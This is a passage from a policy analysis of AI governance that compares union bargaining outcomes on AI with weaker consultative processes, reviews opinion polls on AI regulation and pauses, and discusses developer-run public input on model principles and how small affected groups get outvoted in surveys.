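The actors' agreement also affects people who had no part in negotiating it. From July 2027, producers will need a performer's consent before using a replica to dub that performer into another language. This may give some work back to voice actors in Lisbon who dub foreign films. But if the American performer agrees, perhaps for a fee, the voice actor in Lisbon loses the work and gets nothing. The clause protects performers' control over their own voices, and any benefit to foreign voice actors is incidental.

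### Did the power to block make the difference?

The table sets out each group's position, with the demand that is easiest to follow through to the final text.

| Group | Position | Demand | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society, EU code | Consulted | Make providers assess risks to fundamental rights | Providers must look for such risks but decide whether they are systemic |
| Model providers, EU code | Consulted on the code, able to block their own commitment | For Meta, nothing beyond the Act | Meta stayed out, and the code went ahead |
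| Poorer countries, UN Dialogue | Consulted | Help with computing power and skills | A summary that recognises the gaps |
| Screenwriters, 2023 | Able to block | Limits on AI writing, AI source material and training | Most of the first two, none of the third |
| Video-game performers, 2025 | Able to block | Consent and disclosure for replicas | Consent, payment, reports and suspension during strikes |
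| Screenwriters, 2026 | Able to block the contract, consulted on licences | Control over the use of scripts for training | Notice and a meeting |
| Film and television actors, 2026 | Able to block | Tighter rules on replicas and synthetics | Stronger consent rules, and arbitration over synthetics |

These cases broadly fit the theory. Groups that could withhold something the other side needed got specific commitments they can enforce, while the consulted groups got softer wording or an acknowledgement of their concerns. Admission alone did little for the 163 delegations in Geneva, and the writers had been negotiating with the studios for years before the studios agreed to limits on AI.

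But these groups differed in what they asked for as well as in their power to block. The unions asked for narrow terms, such as a fee for rewriting an AI draft, which are easy to write into a contract. A demand to "protect fundamental rights" is much harder to turn into a rule that a company can follow and a regulator can check. Consulted groups might do better if they arrived with a proposed clause and a way to test compliance.

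The unions also had legal rights, since American employers must bargain in good faith with a union that represents their workers. Unions have staff, lawyers and members who have agreed to act together as well. No law obliges a developer to bargain with hospitals or with Portugal. Any difference in outcome between unions and civil society groups could therefore come from legal rights, organisation or the ability to block, and three cases are too few to separate these.

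The studios may also have conceded little in 2023, because AI systems weren't yet good enough to replace a screenwriter. The 2026 talks were a harder test because AI had improved, and the writers' new gains on AI were small. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* remarked on how little there was about AI in the writers' summary. The small gains could mean that the union cared more about health insurance, or that a strike frightens studios less as AI improves.

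That second possibility is a problem for workers who rely on strikes, because a strike hurts an employer only if the employer can't easily do without the strikers. Each improvement in AI may weaken the threat that makes the AI clauses enforceable in the long run. The actors have partly prepared for this by keeping many replicas out of future disputes, but neither they nor the writers can stop studios abroad from making films with synthetics.

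The EU code also shows that groups without a veto can sometimes change a text if they can point to a law that the decision-makers must follow. Critics of the third draft couldn't stop the code, but a court might later have had to compare it with the Act. This is closer to the example where the public had no seat in the talks but was protected by liability. For a group that can't organise a strike, a legal duty that others can enforce may be a more realistic goal than a seat in the negotiations.

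The bargaining power of people affected by a frontier AI release depends on what the developer needs from them. Studios had to settle because they wanted the writers back. If a developer needs large customers, a group of hospitals could refuse to buy its model until it agreed to protect patient data. That agreement wouldn't protect the hospitals from attackers, however, and the developer doesn't need their help to release a model that exposes them to attack.

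## Surveys and public consultations on who should decide

A union can ask its members to approve a deal, as SAG-AFTRA did with the video-game agreement. The general public has no such organisation, so people who claim to speak for it in debates about AI often quote opinion polls. A poll can show what people want governments to do about AI without showing whether they themselves want a say in the decision.

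### What people want done

In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

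Support for stricter rules persists when survey questions mention a cost. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, and the 1,007 likely voters surveyed still preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban.

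Results on a pause vary more. Verasight asked about a pause that "some experts" had proposed and that would end once stronger regulations were in place (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 2025). Data for Progress asked about a bill that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence (reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Politico compared support for pausing more advanced models with support for continuing (reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

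| Poll | Respondents | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Temporary pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Pause on more advanced models | 48% | 31% |

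The two September polls are 20 points apart, but 21% of Politico's respondents took neither side, compared with 7% in the other poll. Among those who chose a side, 61% backed the pause in Politico's poll and 73% backed the bill in the other. The remaining gap could come from the wording or the choice of respondents.

A *Wall Street Journal* poll found that 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites these figures and links to the newspaper's video about the poll, but doesn't give the sample, dates or exact question. If a single question covered both kinds of pause, people who only wanted to stop a data centre near them could have said yes. An ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll found that about two thirds of Americans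 oppose new data centres, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Other questions also combine proposals. Gizmodo reports that 55% of respondents in another survey chose a statement that tech companies shouldn't make "unlimited profits" from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. The opposing statement was that companies should be able to make whatever profits the free market allows. Neither statement suited respondents who wanted companies to pay displaced workers but opposed a limit on profits.

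The *Wall Street Journal* figures don't show that most people object to executives and officials making these decisions in private, though Austin cites them as evidence for this. Someone could want the president to order a pause without consulting anybody, and someone else could want a referendum in order to vote against a pause.

### Whom people would put in charge

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered US voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry's lead depends on the poll listing Congress and the president separately, since these two parts of the federal government together got 35%.

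In May 2026, the same pollsters asked 1,002 voters about each body separately. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54% thought the technology industry should have "a great deal of responsibility", 51% said the same of the federal government, and 39% of state governments. The gap between the industry and the federal government is small enough to be due to chance.

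People who assign responsibility to the industry may want it to have duties rather than power. A voter can hold a chemical company responsible for its waste without wanting it to write the rules on dumping. *National AI Toplines*, a November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters by the campaign group Demand Progress, found that 12% trusted AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety", while 70% distrusted them.

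Many Americans don't trust the government either. In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). The AP-NORC poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party would do better than the other.

People may therefore want companies and officials to monitor each other. In September 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults, who thought that companies and the government should manage AI together (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). The White House accord, signed 11 days after the survey ended, roughly matches that view. But more respondents wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, and the accord relies on voluntary commitments. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*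 (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. By contrast, officials of a single administration lead the accord's task force.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain in late 2024. Of these, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Most respondents therefore wanted officials to be able to block such products on the public's behalf.

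In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. People abroad therefore had relatively little trust in the US government, which took part in the GPT-5.6 talks. A Fox News poll in May 2026 surveyed only Americans, who were almost evenly split between coordinating with other countries (51%) and acting independently (49%).

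### Whether people want a say themselves

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by the politician Alex Bores. Both Democratic and Republican voters thought the American public should decide the future of AI development, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. Bores wants to "give the American people a say in how AI develops", a phrase that Gioino (2026) uses as the title of an article about him.

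This is the best evidence in these polls that people want more public control, but "the public should decide" could mean several things. Some respondents may want a referendum, and others may only want elected politicians to decide instead of executives. AI also ranked last among 13 issues that the voters said they cared about, so support for public control doesn't show that many would spend their free time taking part in decisions.

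A poll could separate these views by asking whether people would be content for their member of Congress to vote on a release, whether they would want to send comments to a regulator, and whether they would serve on a panel that could delay the release. Someone might say yes to the first and no to the other two. Pollsters could also ask who should represent hospitals or foreign users, since people may want a group to have a vote even if they don't belong to it.

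Pollsters cannot survey future generations. They can ask living people how much they would give up for those generations, but the answers would measure the respondents' generosity. The ABC News poll included a related question about human extinction, which 33% of respondents considered a high risk of AI's growth. However, a person who fears extinction may still oppose giving a proxy for future people any power over a release.

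### Consultations run by developers

Developers have also asked the public for advice on how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a model. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, aiming for a representative mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. Participants voted online on short rules for an AI model and could propose their own. They added more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

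The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, then kept those with broad support among people who otherwise tended to vote differently. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one small model on each set of principles. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

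Anthropic kept its own constitution, but it later adopted a principle from the public one for its Claude 3 models, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Many people without disabilities must have supported that principle. A demand that matters greatly to a small group but divides everyone else would probably not have made the list.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. When OpenAI updated the document in February 2025, it said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their views on model behaviour with the Model Spec, found that the two largely agreed, and changed some rules where they didn't.

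According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, but deferred some and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also published the data, so outsiders can look for complaints it passed over.

Both companies chose the topics and kept the final decision, so the participants were only consulted. They gave views on how a model should behave, which is only one part of a deployment. They could not decide when a model would come out, who would get early access or who would pay for harm. OpenAI describes such feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but "control" is a strong word because the company can decline the advice.

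A global sample of 1,000 can also include very few people from many countries. If OpenAI had chosen its respondents in proportion to population, about one would have come from Portugal.

### Twenty people in a thousand

Every survey excludes some people through its choice of whom to sample. Polls of registered US voters, for example, leave out children and hospital staff in Lisbon. Even when a sample represents everyone perfectly, a small group with a lot at stake can lose out because few respondents belong to it.

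Suppose, with invented figures, that a quick release would benefit 980 of every 1,000 people by 1 unit each and harm the other 20, who rely on hospitals with vulnerable software, by 100 units each. The total benefit would be 980 units and the total harm 2,000. If everyone in a representative sample of 1,000 answered a poll according to their own interests, 98% would support the quick release. For a majority to oppose it, at least 481 of the others would have to side with the 20.

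A larger sample wouldn't change this, because a poll of 10,000 would include about 200 people from the smaller group and still show 98% support. Someone who loses 100 would still count the same as someone who gains 1. Weighting each person's answer by how much they stand to gain or lose would reverse the result.

CBS News and YouGov weighted their sample by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, but those characteristics don't identify people whose hospital runs old software.

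The poll would also be a poor measure of what the 20 think. If 12 of them (60%) wanted a delay, the margin of error would be about 21 points, compared with about 3 for the whole sample. An even smaller group might not appear at all. If one person in 10,000 manages a hospital's computer security, a random sample of 1,000 will include none of them about 90% of the time.

Small panels have the same difficulty, although their members can learn more about the subject than survey respondents do. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, recalls in the Deccan Herald that 11 members of the public followed events alongside the 2023 AI summit in Britain and made recommendations. If organisers choose 11 people at random, there is an 80% chance that the panel will include nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. The same would apply to a citizens' track at the UN if it were that small.

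Researchers can partly solve this problem by *oversampling*, or interviewing extra members of a small group. With 500 interviews, the margin of error for the group would fall to about 4 points. But researchers normally scale the group back to its 2% of the population when they calculate the overall result, which would still be 98% support. Readers would see the group's objections only if the researchers reported its answers separately.

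The result also depends on what people know about their own position. If nobody knows in advance who the 20 will be, each person has a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of about 1. If they all knew these odds and cared only about their own expected gain, all 1,000 would oppose the release that 98% supported before. Their uncertainty resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance. In practice, people may wrongly assume they are safe, especially if the developer keeps its test results private.

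Respondents may also care about the other people a release would harm. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally but only 42% said it was good for society, which suggests that people distinguish their own interests from society's. Concern for others can help the 20 only if respondents know about the harm. People would probably answer a question about a model that could speed up medical research differently from one about a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals, even if both questions described the same release.

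Before a release, a developer could survey hospital security staff, including staff abroad, separately from the national poll. It could let an independent organisation write the questions and publish the answers. The hospitals would still have no vote, but officials could see their objections alongside the poll results.
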